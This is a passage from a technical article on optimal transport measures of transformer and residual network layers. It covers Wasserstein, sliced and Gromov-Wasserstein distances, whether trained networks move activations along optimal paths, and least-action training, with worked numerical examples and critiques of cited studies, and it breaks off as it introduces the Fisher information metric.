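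Pandey and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measures, unlike probes, don't require anyone to name a property in advance. But an angle of 0.8 radians means little by itself, and they could connect curvature with reasoning only because they had already sorted the prompts by type, much as someone training a probe has to label the inputs. They call their findings observational because they didn't alter any activations to see whether the output changed.

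## Wasserstein distances between layers

Path length and turning angle follow each input separately through the network, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares whole layer clouds.

### The cheapest way to move a cloud

Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a hole of a different shape with the least effort. Suppose one layer's activations are points at 0 and 4, the next layer's are at 1 and 7, and we measure the effort of each move by its squared length. Moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 7 takes an average effort of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while moving 0 to 7 and 4 to 1 takes (49 + 9)/2 = 29. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smaller average, √5, or about 2.24.

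One-to-one pairings are impossible when the clouds have different numbers of points, so Leonid Kantorovich's version of 1942 lets a point split its mass among several destinations. A coupling π is a table whose entry $\pi_{ij}$ gives the share of the total that goes from point i of the first cloud to point j of the second. Each row must add up to the mass at that point of the first cloud, and each column to the mass at that point of the second. Fraiman (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations*, gives the definition for any power of the distance. With squares it is

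$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where Π(μ, ν) contains every coupling of the clouds μ and ν. Using plain distances instead of squares gives $W_1$. Both are true metrics, unlike 1 minus CKA.

The squared Wasserstein distance is the sum of the squared distance between the clouds' averages and the squared Wasserstein distance between the clouds after centering. In the example, the averages, 2 and 4, contribute 4, and the centered clouds, at ±2 and ±3, contribute 1.

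Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that the cheapest coupling has a simple form under certain conditions. The cost must be squared distance, both distributions must have a finite average squared length, and the first must have a density, with no mass concentrated on single points or thin surfaces. Then there is exactly one cheapest coupling. It sends everything at x to a single destination

$$T(x)=\nabla\varphi(x)$$

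where φ is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downward. Conversely, any such map is the cheapest way between the clouds it connects. On a line, the slope of a convex function never falls from left to right, so the cheapest map keeps the points in order. In more dimensions it can shift or stretch a cloud but not rotate it, because a matrix gives the gradient of a convex function only if it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

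A finite sample of activations has no density, so the optimal coupling may not be unique. For example, if the starting points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the destinations are (0, 1) and (0, −1), every possible move has squared length 2, so every coupling is optimal.

For two normal (Gaussian) distributions with means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, there is no need to search over couplings:

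$$W_2^2=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, it gives 9 + 1 = 10. For clouds that aren't Gaussian, the formula gives only a lower bound, because it uses only means and covariances. For example, a cloud with half its points at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard normal distribution, so the formula gives 0, but the true distance is about 0.64.

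### A layer that negates the answer

Suppose a token at 0 encodes "false", a token at 1 encodes "true", and a layer swaps them. Each token moves by 1 and the answer is negated. But the cloud still has one point at 0 and one at 1, so the optimal coupling moves nothing and the Wasserstein distance is 0. If the layer instead adds 1 to both tokens, the points move to 1 and 2 and the distance is 1, even though "false" is still one unit to the left of "true" and a later layer could subtract the shift.

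A plot of Wasserstein distance against depth therefore can't show how much each layer computes. A layer with a value near zero may do nothing or may reverse the network's answer on every input, and a peak may come from a shift that doesn't affect the output. A large value does prove that the activations moved a long way. Pairing each input's activations before and after the layer is one possible coupling, so $W_2$ is at most the root-mean-square distance they moved.

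The Wasserstein distance does not depend on which points are paired, and this matters most when the task is to match pairs. In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that place captions and videos in a common space. They tried to use the geometry of each pair of text and video layers to predict how well a caption would retrieve its video. Reassigning the captions to the wrong videos would ruin retrieval but leave the Wasserstein distance between the caption and video clouds unchanged. Measures that used the pairing, such as the Procrustes error on pairs held out from the fitting, explained retrieval better than distances between whole distributions did.

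The Wasserstein distance avoids one weakness of CKA. Deleting the second feature of the square from the earlier sections moves every corner by 1, so $W_2$ is 1. If the first feature is stretched tenfold before the deletion, $W_2$ is still 1, whereas CKA was 0.99995, close to its maximum of 1. However, the stretch alone gives a $W_2$ of 9, even though it loses no information.

### Estimating the distance from samples

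The error in a Wasserstein distance estimated from n sampled points in d dimensions shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ once d exceeds 4. Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is 65,536 times as many in 16 dimensions and about $10^{231}$ in 768, the width of a small language model.

The error arises even when two samples of 1,000 points come from the same standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The true distance is 0, but two random points have an average squared distance of 2,000. Even the nearest of 1,000 points is typically at a squared distance of about 1,750, so no pairing can bring the estimate near 0. Real layer clouds are less extreme because the error depends on the dimension of the cloud, not the number of neurons.

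Researchers can avoid this noise by using the same inputs at both layers, but the Wasserstein distance may then reduce to a simpler measure. If every activation moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the optimal pairing matches each input's activation at one layer with the same input's activation at the other. The Wasserstein distance then equals the root-mean-square step length, which takes far less computing. One would expect small steps and widely spaced activations in a residual network with thousands of dimensions.

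Quemy used separate samples of 4,000 tokens for the two layers, projected the activations onto 16 dimensions, and subtracted a noise floor, the cost of matching two independent samples from the same layer. Even so, at three successive transitions in the middle of Pythia-160m, the floor was 2.5 to 2.9 times the token-specific movement. Only four of the 12 transitions in Pythia-160m and five of the 24 in Pythia-410m passed Quemy's test for a measurable token-specific cost. The projection also discards any movement outside the 16 dimensions. In Pythia-160m, it retained 83% of the token-specific movement at one transition but only 16% at another.

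Entropic smoothing makes the calculation faster and less sensitive to individual points. It replaces the minimum cost with

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon H(\pi)\Big),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The entropy H rewards couplings that spread the mass widely, and ε controls how much. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem by starting from the table $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until both have the right sums. (Attention goes halfway. As Fraiman points out, softmax makes each token's outgoing weights add up to 1 but puts no constraint on how much weight a token receives.)

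Smoothing spreads each point's mass over several points. For the cloud with points at 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the best smoothed coupling of the cloud with itself sends 27% of each point's mass to the other point, so the transport cost is 0.27 instead of 0. As ε grows, this cost approaches 0.5, the cost of pairing at random. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each cloud's smoothed cost to itself from the smoothed cost between the two clouds.

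The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension, where sorting both sets of points gives the cheapest pairing. One projects the clouds onto M random directions, sorts the projections and averages:

$$SW_2(X,Y)=\Big[\frac1M\sum_{q=1}^{M}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x^{(q)}_{(i)}-y^{(q)}_{(i)}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

Here $x^{(q)}_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest projection of the first cloud in direction q. Each direction can pair the points differently, so the result understates the squared distance under any single pairing. For example, the clouds with points at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) have identical projections along the diagonals. Averaging over all directions gives a squared distance of 0.36. Multiplying by the number of dimensions, which makes the sliced distance exact for a pure shift, gives 0.73, but the true value is 2. Quemy used this rescaled version as a lower bound because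 it involves no pairing in high dimensions and could include every token type. Another variant keeps only the direction with the largest distance. *LaCoOT Layer Collapse through Optimal Transport* (Quetu, 2025) penalises this largest distance during training to make layers removable.

### Comparing distances within each layer

The Wasserstein distance requires both clouds to lie in one space, but a layer with 768 neurons and one with 3,072 have no space in common. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) describes the usual way round this, which is to compare the distances inside one cloud with the distances inside the other. If $D^X_{ik}$ is the distance between points i and k of the first cloud, and $D^Y_{jl}$ the distance between points j and l of the second, then

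$$GW^2(X,Y)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D^X_{ik}-D^Y_{jl}\big)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

When a coupling matches i with j and k with l, the objective adds a penalty for any difference between the distance from i to k and the distance from j to l. Because the objective depends on pairs of matches rather than single matches, its exact minimum is hard to find, and software usually computes an approximate one.

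For the "false" token at 0 and the "true" token at 1, the measures compare as follows.

| What the layer does | New positions (false, true) | Root-mean-square step | $W_2$ | Gromov-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the tokens | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to both | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubles both | 0, 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Merges them | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance ignores shifts as well as swaps, and it can't distinguish a harmless doubling from a merger that destroys the answer.

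Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, used it to look for groups of layers that perform a common function. (The paper at one point describes the method as matching neurons, but its formula matches inputs.) They began with a three-block transformer whose function at each stage they knew, because they had trained the blocks one after another to compute

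$$c_1=(a+b)\bmod 59,\quad c_2=(c_1+b)\bmod 31,\quad c=(c_2+b)\bmod 17$$

from two numbers a and b, where "mod" takes the remainder after division. They then measured the Gromov-Wasserstein distance from each of 93 sites in the network to the correct intermediate results. The output of block 1 was closest to $c_1$ and the output of block 2 was closest to $c_2$, as it should be. For the final result, nine sites were about equally close. Linear probes also located $c_1$ and $c_2$ correctly, but each gave a perfect reading at 21 other sites too.

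The method did less well without the known results to guide it. The 93 sites fell into three groups that do not separate the network's three functions, although Gao and colleagues point out that the number of groups and functions is the same. The groups cut across the 31-site blocks, and one contained roughly sites 20 to 44 and 52 to 72.

Their larger test used BERT, a 12-block language model, which they fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Both visual inspection and a clustering algorithm put blocks 1 to 8 in one group and blocks 9 to 12 in another. Before fine-tuning, the blocks differed little. The groups stayed much the same across three random seeds, but the boundary between them came a little later on a second set of texts, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

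Gao and colleagues compared the Gromov-Wasserstein distance with nine other measures, including Euclidean distance, ordinary Wasserstein distance and CCA. In BERT, CKA found similar blocks but with more variation inside them, and most of the other measures gave less distinct groups. For a small image classifier, they preferred the Gromov-Wasserstein distance because it jumped where the shape of a ship in the input picture stopped being visible in the activations. This standard is subjective, and what a person can recognise in an activation may have little to do with what the next layer uses.

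To check the groups against performance, they froze the early blocks of BERT and fine-tuned only the later ones on Yelp.

| Blocks fine-tuned | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 97.87 |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47 |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43 |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19 |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70 |
| 12 only | 93.11 |

Freezing block 8 lowers accuracy by 0.04 points and freezing block 9 lowers it by another 0.24, which is consistent with a boundary between them. But the drops keep growing, and freezing block 11, in the middle of a supposed group, causes by far the largest. Accuracy would probably fall in much the same way wherever the boundary was.

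Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned shortened versions of BERT. A model with four blocks reached 97.86% on Yelp, almost the same as the full model, and they connect this with the four distinctive blocks they had found. However, those were the last four blocks, and the shortened model kept the first four. The result shows that the task needs few blocks, but it doesn't confirm that the last four form a distinct group.

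*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the extra computation is worthwhile. It calculated Gromov-Wasserstein distances between layers from 256 passages per model, after dividing each layer's distances by their average to remove scale. Pairs of layers with high CKA had small Gromov-Wasserstein distances, and the distances grew with the number of layers between them. This agreement supports the CKA results, but it also means that the Gromov-Wasserstein heatmap added little to the CKA heatmap.

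### Wasserstein profiles of transformers

*A Geometric Analysis of Transformer Representations via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the broadest claim about Wasserstein distance and depth. It is a blog post about a project that began at a weekend hackathon, the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*. The project ran a batch of inputs through a transformer and computed the Sinkhorn distance between each layer and the next. In a trained model, the distances were large at the first layers, small in the middle and large again at the end. The post interprets these stages as encoding, refinement and decoding. It also reports that entropy fell after the first stage and rose towards the output, and describes the middle as an information bottleneck.

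In the project's control, an untrained model, the distances were high and erratic at every depth, so the U shape probably comes from training. Its interpretation is much less certain. The distances compare activations of the same batch at successive layers, so they may largely reproduce the average step length. A shift shared by all the activations could also produce the peaks, especially the final one. In Quemy's measurements, this shift accounts for about 99% of the squared Wasserstein distance at the last transition of Pythia-160m. Software can also add to the final peak. For example, the Transformers library returns the last activation of many models after a final normalisation step, but the earlier ones before it. A tall bar at the last layer might therefore reflect only a change of scale or position, not decoding.

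A different measure gives better support for the bottleneck. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions they occupy, dipped in the middle layers of models from four families: Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In Pythia-410M the dip was absent at initialisation and deepened during training. But activations that occupy fewer directions can still move a long way between layers, so the dip doesn't show that the middle layers do little.

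In some papers, the "Wasserstein distance" between layers doesn't compare their activations directly. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) summarises each layer of a vision transformer as a persistence diagram, which records the scales at which clusters and loops in the layer's activations appear and disappear, then measures the distance between the diagrams of successive layers. The distances shrank over training and stayed largest around the early and last blocks. They don't show what the layers with large distances contribute to the output.

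Khan, in *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers*, work listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference for 2026, connects Wasserstein distances with the curvature of attention. Khan treats an attention head as a random walk, in which a token's attention weights are the probabilities of stepping to each of the other tokens or staying put. If $a_i$ is the distribution of weights for token i and d(i, j) is the distance between two tokens, their Ollivier-Ricci curvature is

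$$\kappa(i,j)=1-\frac{W_1(a_i,a_j)}{d(i,j)}$$

*HELM* (2025), which uses the measure on graphs, explains that the curvature is positive when walks from the two points tend to converge and negative when they diverge. Suppose tokens at 0 and 1 each keep 75% of their weight and give 25% to the other. The walks then end at 0.25 and 0.75 on average, and both $W_1$ and the curvature are 0.5. If each token gives all its weight to the other, $W_1$ stays at 1 and the curvature is 0, so this measure also doesn't detect a swap.

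When every pair of tokens has curvature of at least κ, one step of the walk brings any two distributions μ and ν closer:

$$W_1(\mu A,\nu A)\le(1-\kappa)\,W_1(\mu,\nu)$$

where μA is the distribution after the step. To see why, match μ with ν as cheaply as possible, then let each matched pair take its step. Every pair ends up closer by the required factor on average. This is a result about attention weights alone. The head also multiplies the activations by its learned matrices, and a map that stretches distances by up to K can stretch $W_1$ by up to K, as *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) proves. With K = 2, the matrices could undo the halving in the example.

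Khan found that attention in pretrained GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium became more contractive with depth, and that loops in the token cloud became shorter-lived. Khan also tested the contraction directly by applying the attention heads to random distributions, which checks the inference from curvature to contraction. Attributing the trend to learning would require a comparison with an untrained model, and Khan's abstract doesn't mention one.

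*Part 1*, the first post in a LessWrong series on clustering in transformers, reports that the tokens of an untrained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, collapsed to a single point sooner than those of the trained model. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes how idealised attention layers, all with the same matrices, can move tokens along the path of steepest increase in an "interaction energy", with steepness measured by Wasserstein distance, so the energy should rise steadily. In the LessWrong post's tests, it generally did so in the models with random weights but in none of the trained ones. This suggests that training partly counteracts the collapse that the architecture produces.

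## Do trained networks move activations along optimal paths?

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one layer's cloud of activations into another's. A network may move the activations more than this. Several papers argue that training pushes residual networks towards the minimum. If they are right, the two clouds alone are enough to work out where a layer sends each point.

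### The argument from weight decay

A residual network adds a step to each activation at every layer. If the steps are small, the activations behave like particles in a moving fluid, with depth as time and a velocity $v_t(x)$ at each point x and time t. In 2000, Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier related the Wasserstein distance to the kinetic energy of such flows:

$$W_2^2(\mu_0,\mu_1)=\min_v\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_t(x_t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

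The minimum is over all flows that carry the cloud $\mu_0$ at time 0 to the cloud $\mu_1$ at time 1. A particle uses the least energy between two points by moving in a straight line at constant speed, and that energy is the squared distance between the points. The flow with the least total energy therefore moves every particle this way to its destination in the optimal pairing.

For a network with n layers, the energy is n times the sum of each layer's average squared step. A point that moves from 0 to 2 in two equal steps has energy 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which is the squared distance. If it moves the whole distance in the first layer and then stays there, the energy is 2 × (4 + 0) = 8. If it overshoots to 3 and then returns to 2, the energy is 2 × (9 + 1) = 20.

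Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, argue that weight decay keeps this energy low. Weight decay is a standard part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Their residual block computes

$$v(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\sigma(x))$$

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. This never lengthens a vector, and a matrix lengthens one by at most a factor of its Frobenius norm, so

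$$\lVert v(x)\rVert^2\le\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2\le\tfrac14\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big)^2\lVert x\rVert^2$$

As long as the weights and activations of a residual network stay within fixed limits, the total energy is at most a constant times the weight-decay penalty. Plain networks, which lack residual connections, have no such bound, because a layer whose weights are all zero has zero penalty but still moves every activation to the origin, which may be far away.

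Gai and Zhang conclude that residual networks trained with weight decay approximate the optimal transport flow. They prove that under such a flow, two activations that start a distance $a$ apart and end a distance $b$ apart never come closer than $ab/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. For $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, this bound is 2.4. Because the activations stay apart, a little noise is unlikely to mix them up.

Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion without weight decay. They suggest that networks start with small weights, so their steps are small, and that gradient descent doesn't change the size of the steps much. They trained nine-block image classifiers from different starting weights and found that the classifiers with lower energy were more accurate on new images.

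### What the argument leaves open

Real networks move activations in finite steps, which can do things a smooth flow can't. In a flow on a line, two particles can never change places, because they would have to meet on the way and would then stay together. A residual layer that adds 1 − 2x to every x swaps 0 and 1 in one step. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander et al., 2022) shows that a residual network need not approach a flow as layers are added, unless the function its layers compute changes smoothly with depth. It also proves that gradient descent preserves this smoothness, but only for linear residual functions and a small enough initial loss.

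A more serious problem is that a small upper bound on the energy doesn't guarantee that the energy is minimal. Suppose three layers must take a single activation from 1 to 8, and each layer adds $w_2w_1x$ to its input $x$.

| Path | Energy | Smallest possible weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1, 3.33, 5.67, 8 | 49 | 6.89 |
| Doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8 | 63 | 6 |

Weight decay favours doubling, which uses more energy, because a large step needs less weight when the activation is already large.

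Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, work out what small weights favour in a more general case. They study "leaky" residual networks, in which every layer also shrinks its input. If A is the matrix of activations, $\dot A$ its rate of change with depth and $\tilde L$ the strength of the leak, which acts like depth, the cost in weights at each point along the path is

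$$\frac{\tilde L}{2}\lVert A\rVert_K^2+\langle\dot A,A\rangle_K+\frac{1}{2\tilde L}\lVert\dot A\rVert_K^2$$

The subscript K marks a norm that penalizes movement more in directions where the activations are small. The last term is a kinetic energy in this norm. The first term is the penalty for keeping the activations from leaking away, and it roughly measures how many dimensions they occupy. The middle term matters little. As $\tilde L$ grows, the first term dominates. In the optimal network, the activations then jump to a low-dimensional arrangement, stay there for most of the layers and jump out again at the end, even if this is a large detour.

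Ordinary residual networks have no leak, but Jacot and Kaiser show that one with very large outputs is equivalent to a leaky network with smaller outputs. Common training objectives make outputs keep growing.

Training also determines where the path ends. A classifier only needs the classes to be separable at the last layer, which is true of many possible final clouds. Karkar and colleagues account for this by seeking the lowest transport cost to any acceptable final cloud. Measurements of efficiency usually take the network's own final cloud as given. By that standard, a network that goes straight to a cloud 10 units away is perfectly efficient at a transport cost of 100, while one that reaches an equally good cloud 1 unit away at a transport cost of 2 is only 50% efficient.

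The Benamou-Brenier formula is also difficult to apply to transformers. Velocity in the formula depends only on position and time, so particles at the same point must move together. But "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", and attention moves it to different places.

### Attention as a flow of particles

Within a single text, theorists get around this by letting each token's velocity depend on all the others:

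$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j A_{ij}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,V x_j$$

This is the attention formula from the first section with infinitely small steps and a single matrix V in place of $W_OW_V$. The tokens are now interacting particles, and their distribution evolves as a flow whose velocity depends on that distribution. Kan, Li and Osher summarise the main results in *OT-Transformer*: tokens tend to gather in clusters, and under certain restrictions on the weights, attention is a gradient flow, meaning it moves the tokens in the direction that lowers some energy fastest.

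A gradient flow doesn't generally follow the optimal path. Starting from (1, 1), steepest descent on x² + 10y² first heads almost straight down and then bends towards the origin, whereas the optimal path is the straight diagonal line to the origin. So even if attention in real models were a gradient flow, the tokens wouldn't necessarily take optimal paths.

### Straightness and pairing in trained networks

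Gai and Zhang tested their prediction with two scores. For the line-shape score, they rescale every step of an input's path to length 1, then divide the number of steps by the distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A straight path scores 1, and n steps at right angles to one another score √n. The transport score is the fraction of inputs that are paired with their own outputs in the optimal pairing between the first cloud and the last.

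On handwritten digits, a five-block residual network with weight decay fit the theory very well, with a line-shape score of 1.12 and a transport score of 0.96. The fit was weaker on CIFAR-10 photographs. One design there had ten blocks of the same size, and another had four groups of five blocks, with its scores averaged over the groups.

| Design | Weight decay | Test accuracy (%) | Line-shape score | Transport score |
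|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal blocks | 0 | 66.3 | 3.79 | 0.68 |
| Ten equal blocks | 0.001 | 70.3 | 3.90 | 0.83 |
| Ten equal blocks | 0.01 | 88.5 | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| Four groups of five | 0 | 94.1 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Four groups of five | 0.001 | 95.4 | 1.18 | 0.81 |
| Four groups of five | 0.005 | 95.5 | 1.70 | 0.76 |

In the first design, enough weight decay made the paths straighter and the network much more accurate, as predicted, but the agreement with the optimal pairing almost vanished. A plain network with the same weight decay was slightly more accurate (88.9%), although its paths zigzagged (a line-shape score of 6.71). In the second design, the pairing already matched the optimal one perfectly without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the reason. The likelier reason is that residual blocks take short steps in a space of up to 65,536 dimensions, where images lie far apart,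 so each output stays closest to its own input.

Li (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, also found that an input's activations in image classifiers were evenly spaced along a straight line, as an optimal flow requires.

Trained language models, by contrast, move activations along paths that are far from straight. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured more than 30 of these models and found an average line-shape score of 4.25, compared with 6.54 for the same architectures with random weights. Training therefore makes the paths straighter, but for comparison, a 32-layer model whose steps were all at right angles would score 5.66. Training also makes the speed less constant. The untrained models took steps of roughly equal length, while in most of the trained ones the activations grew exponentially with depth,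 like the doubling path in the example above.

Aubry and colleagues link this growth to coupling, their term for different blocks acting along similar directions. If every block stretches the same direction by the same factor, activations grow exponentially along it. Models with stronger coupling scored higher on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. The regularity associated with good performance in language models may therefore have more to do with blocks repeating similar operations than with minimizing energy.

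### Transport efficiency in Pythia

Quemy made the most direct test in September 2026, comparing each layer of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m with the cheapest way to move between the same two clouds. If $d_i$ is the step that the network gives token i, the transport efficiency of a layer is

$$e=\frac{W_2^2(\mu_l,\mu_{l+1})}{\mathbb{E}_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

Since the Wasserstein distance can't exceed the root-mean-square step, e is at most 1, apart from measurement error.

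A shift common to all tokens is always optimal and can hide waste in the rest. Quemy therefore splits the network's cost into A, the squared length of the average step, and P, the average squared length of what remains after subtracting it. If ē is the efficiency of these remaining, token-specific moves, then

$$e=\frac{A+\bar e\,P}{A+P}$$

At the last transition of Pythia-160m, from layer 11 to layer 12, A is 99 times P and ē is 0.86. The overall efficiency is (99 + 0.86)/100 = 0.9986, which rounds to 1, even though Quemy estimates that the transport cost of the token-specific moves is 14 to 27% higher than necessary.

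Quemy subtracted the sampling floor described in the previous section and also ran the same procedure on two movements that are optimal by construction, a shift and a uniform expansion. These movements scored between 0.92 and 1.13 on the token-specific part instead of exactly 1, so Quemy judged each layer against the score an optimal movement would have received there. Quemy drew no conclusion where the floor exceeded 30% of the cost.

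That rule excluded most of the middle layers. Of the nine transitions where Quemy could measure token-specific cost, only the last one in Pythia-160m was clearly worse than optimal, given a precision of 10 to 15%. Some movements that were too small to measure across a single layer became measurable when several layers were treated as one step. Layers 3 to 9 of the smaller model scored 0.97, compared with 0.95 for an optimal movement, and layers 4 to 20 of the larger model scored 0.96, compared with 1.03.

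For very small moves, the efficiency depends on whether the cloud is treated as a continuous distribution or as a finite set of tokens. If a round, continuous cloud turns by a tiny angle, its distribution doesn't change, so the efficiency is 0. But if a finite set of widely spaced tokens makes the same turn, the optimal pairing matches each token with itself, so the efficiency is 1.

High efficiency doesn't show that each token goes to the right place, either. Suppose points at −0.1 and 0.1 move to −10 and 10. The squared distance for each point is 98.01 if they keep their order and 102.01 if they cross, so a network that sends both points to the wrong destination still has an efficiency of 98.01/102.01, or 0.96. When a layer enlarges the cloud this much, all pairings have nearly the same total squared distance.

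Quemy therefore also computed the rank correlation, coordinate by coordinate, between the network's token-specific moves and the optimal ones. In Pythia-160m it was 0.41 at the first transition, between 0.38 and 0.62 at most of the middle ones, 0.80 at the second-to-last and 0.89 at the last. In Pythia-410m it went from 0.50 to 0.88. At the smaller model's first transition, the efficiency was at least 0.94 despite the correlation of only 0.41, perhaps for the reason in the example. The low correlations in the middle layers may be partly due to sampling, since the tokens move less there than the typical gap between sampled points.

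These figures average each token type's activations across contexts. With individual occurrences instead, agreement in Pythia-160m fell from 0.89 to 0.74 at the last transition and from 0.41 to 0.21 at the first.

In a separate comparison of Pythia-160m checkpoints, the agreement at the exit rose from 0.64 in the untrained model to 0.67 after 4,000 training steps and 0.86 at the end of training. The agreement at the entry fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Training therefore doesn't push the whole network towards optimal transport.

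To measure how much of the agreement comes from simply stretching the cloud, Quemy fitted the optimal linear map, which depends only on the means and covariances of the two clouds. At the exit of Pythia-410m, this map explained 90% of the token-specific movement, leaving too little to test. At the exit of Pythia-160m, it explained only 39%, and the remaining movement still agreed with optimal transport, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In the untrained model, a linear map explained 97% of the exit movement, so the initial agreement of 0.64 provides little information about language.

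The result for the smaller model is striking, but it concerns only the roughly 1% of the last layer's squared movement that isn't a shift shared by all the vectors. If the saved activations include the final normalisation step, that step could also account for some of the agreement. Dividing every vector by its length is an optimal transport map, because x/‖x‖ is the gradient of the convex function ‖x‖. In an untrained network, where the vectors have similar lengths, the same step would look almost linear, as Quemy observed.

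Measuring the last layer before and after normalisation would settle this. It would be more useful to replace the layer with its optimal map and check whether the remaining disagreement changes the model's predictions. Quemy suggests such replacements as an application but doesn't try one.

### Training with a transport penalty

Other researchers train networks to take low-energy paths instead of checking whether they already do. Karkar and colleagues added the energy of the steps to the training loss, which they call least-action training. It helped most when data were scarce. With 100 handwritten digits for training, average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 70.0%, but with 500 it rose only from 90.8% to 90.9%. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 91.49% to 91.94%. *Block-wise Training of Residual Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme* (2022) uses a similar penalty when training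 a network one block at a time, to stop early blocks from destroying information that later ones need.

OT-Transformer applies the idea to transformers, but it also changes the architecture. It takes the whole stack of blocks as a single velocity function f and applies it repeatedly:

$$X_{m+1}=X_m+\Delta t\,f(X_m)$$

Here X holds all the tokens of an input, so the model treats a text as one point, which removes the problem of context. The training loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the total energy. *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary transformers with smaller versions of the new design. These are the best test accuracies during training, in percent.

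| Task | Ordinary transformer | Repeated blocks, no penalty | Repeated blocks with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Cats and dogs | 79.3 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Film reviews | 83.9 | 82.7 (very weak penalty) | 84.6 |
| 3D shapes | 87.4 | training failed | 89.9 |

The penalty clearly made training more stable. Training also failed on the film reviews without it, so that row uses a very weak penalty instead of none. The penalty affected accuracy less, and on the digits nearly all the gain in accuracy came from repeating the blocks.

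For a small model trained on Shakespeare, the paper reports a 46% reduction in final test loss, from 2.68 to 1.44. But the ordinary model had reached 1.47 before it began to overfit, so stopping it early would have removed most of the difference. On OpenWebText (9 billion tokens), the new design lowered the loss of a GPT-2-sized model from 3.21 to 3.03 with the same number of parameters. That comparison used one run of each model, and the new design applied its blocks ten times per input, which takes far more computing. The Shakespeare comparisons include no version of the new design without the penalty, so they can't separate the penalty's effect from that of repeating the blocks.

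Kan and colleagues also prove that with the penalty, the best possible flow moves every input in a straight line at constant speed, but the velocity in their proof depends on the correct answer for each input, which a real network doesn't have in advance. Their guarantee that small input changes cause only small output changes requires λ to exceed $TL^2$, where T is the total time and L is the norm of the output layer. In the digit experiment, λ was 0.01 and T was 1, so L would have to be below 0.1 for the guarantee to apply.

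These gains don't show that ordinary networks follow low-energy paths. If they did, penalizing energy would change little. Kan and colleagues' theory even suggests the opposite, because they prove that without the penalty, infinitely many flows solve the training problem equally well, including ones that zigzag or jump immediately to the destination and then stay still. The proof doesn't account for weight decay or the limits of a real architecture, either of which could favour some paths over others.

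## The Fisher information metric at a hidden layer

The Fisher information metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Path lengths and Wasserstein distances instead treat steps of equal length the same in every direction, whether or not they affect the model's answer.

### From KL divergence to a metric

The KL divergence between two predictions p and q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

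where a runs over the tokens. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by z. The first token then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If something adds a small amount δ to z, the divergence between the old and new predictions is

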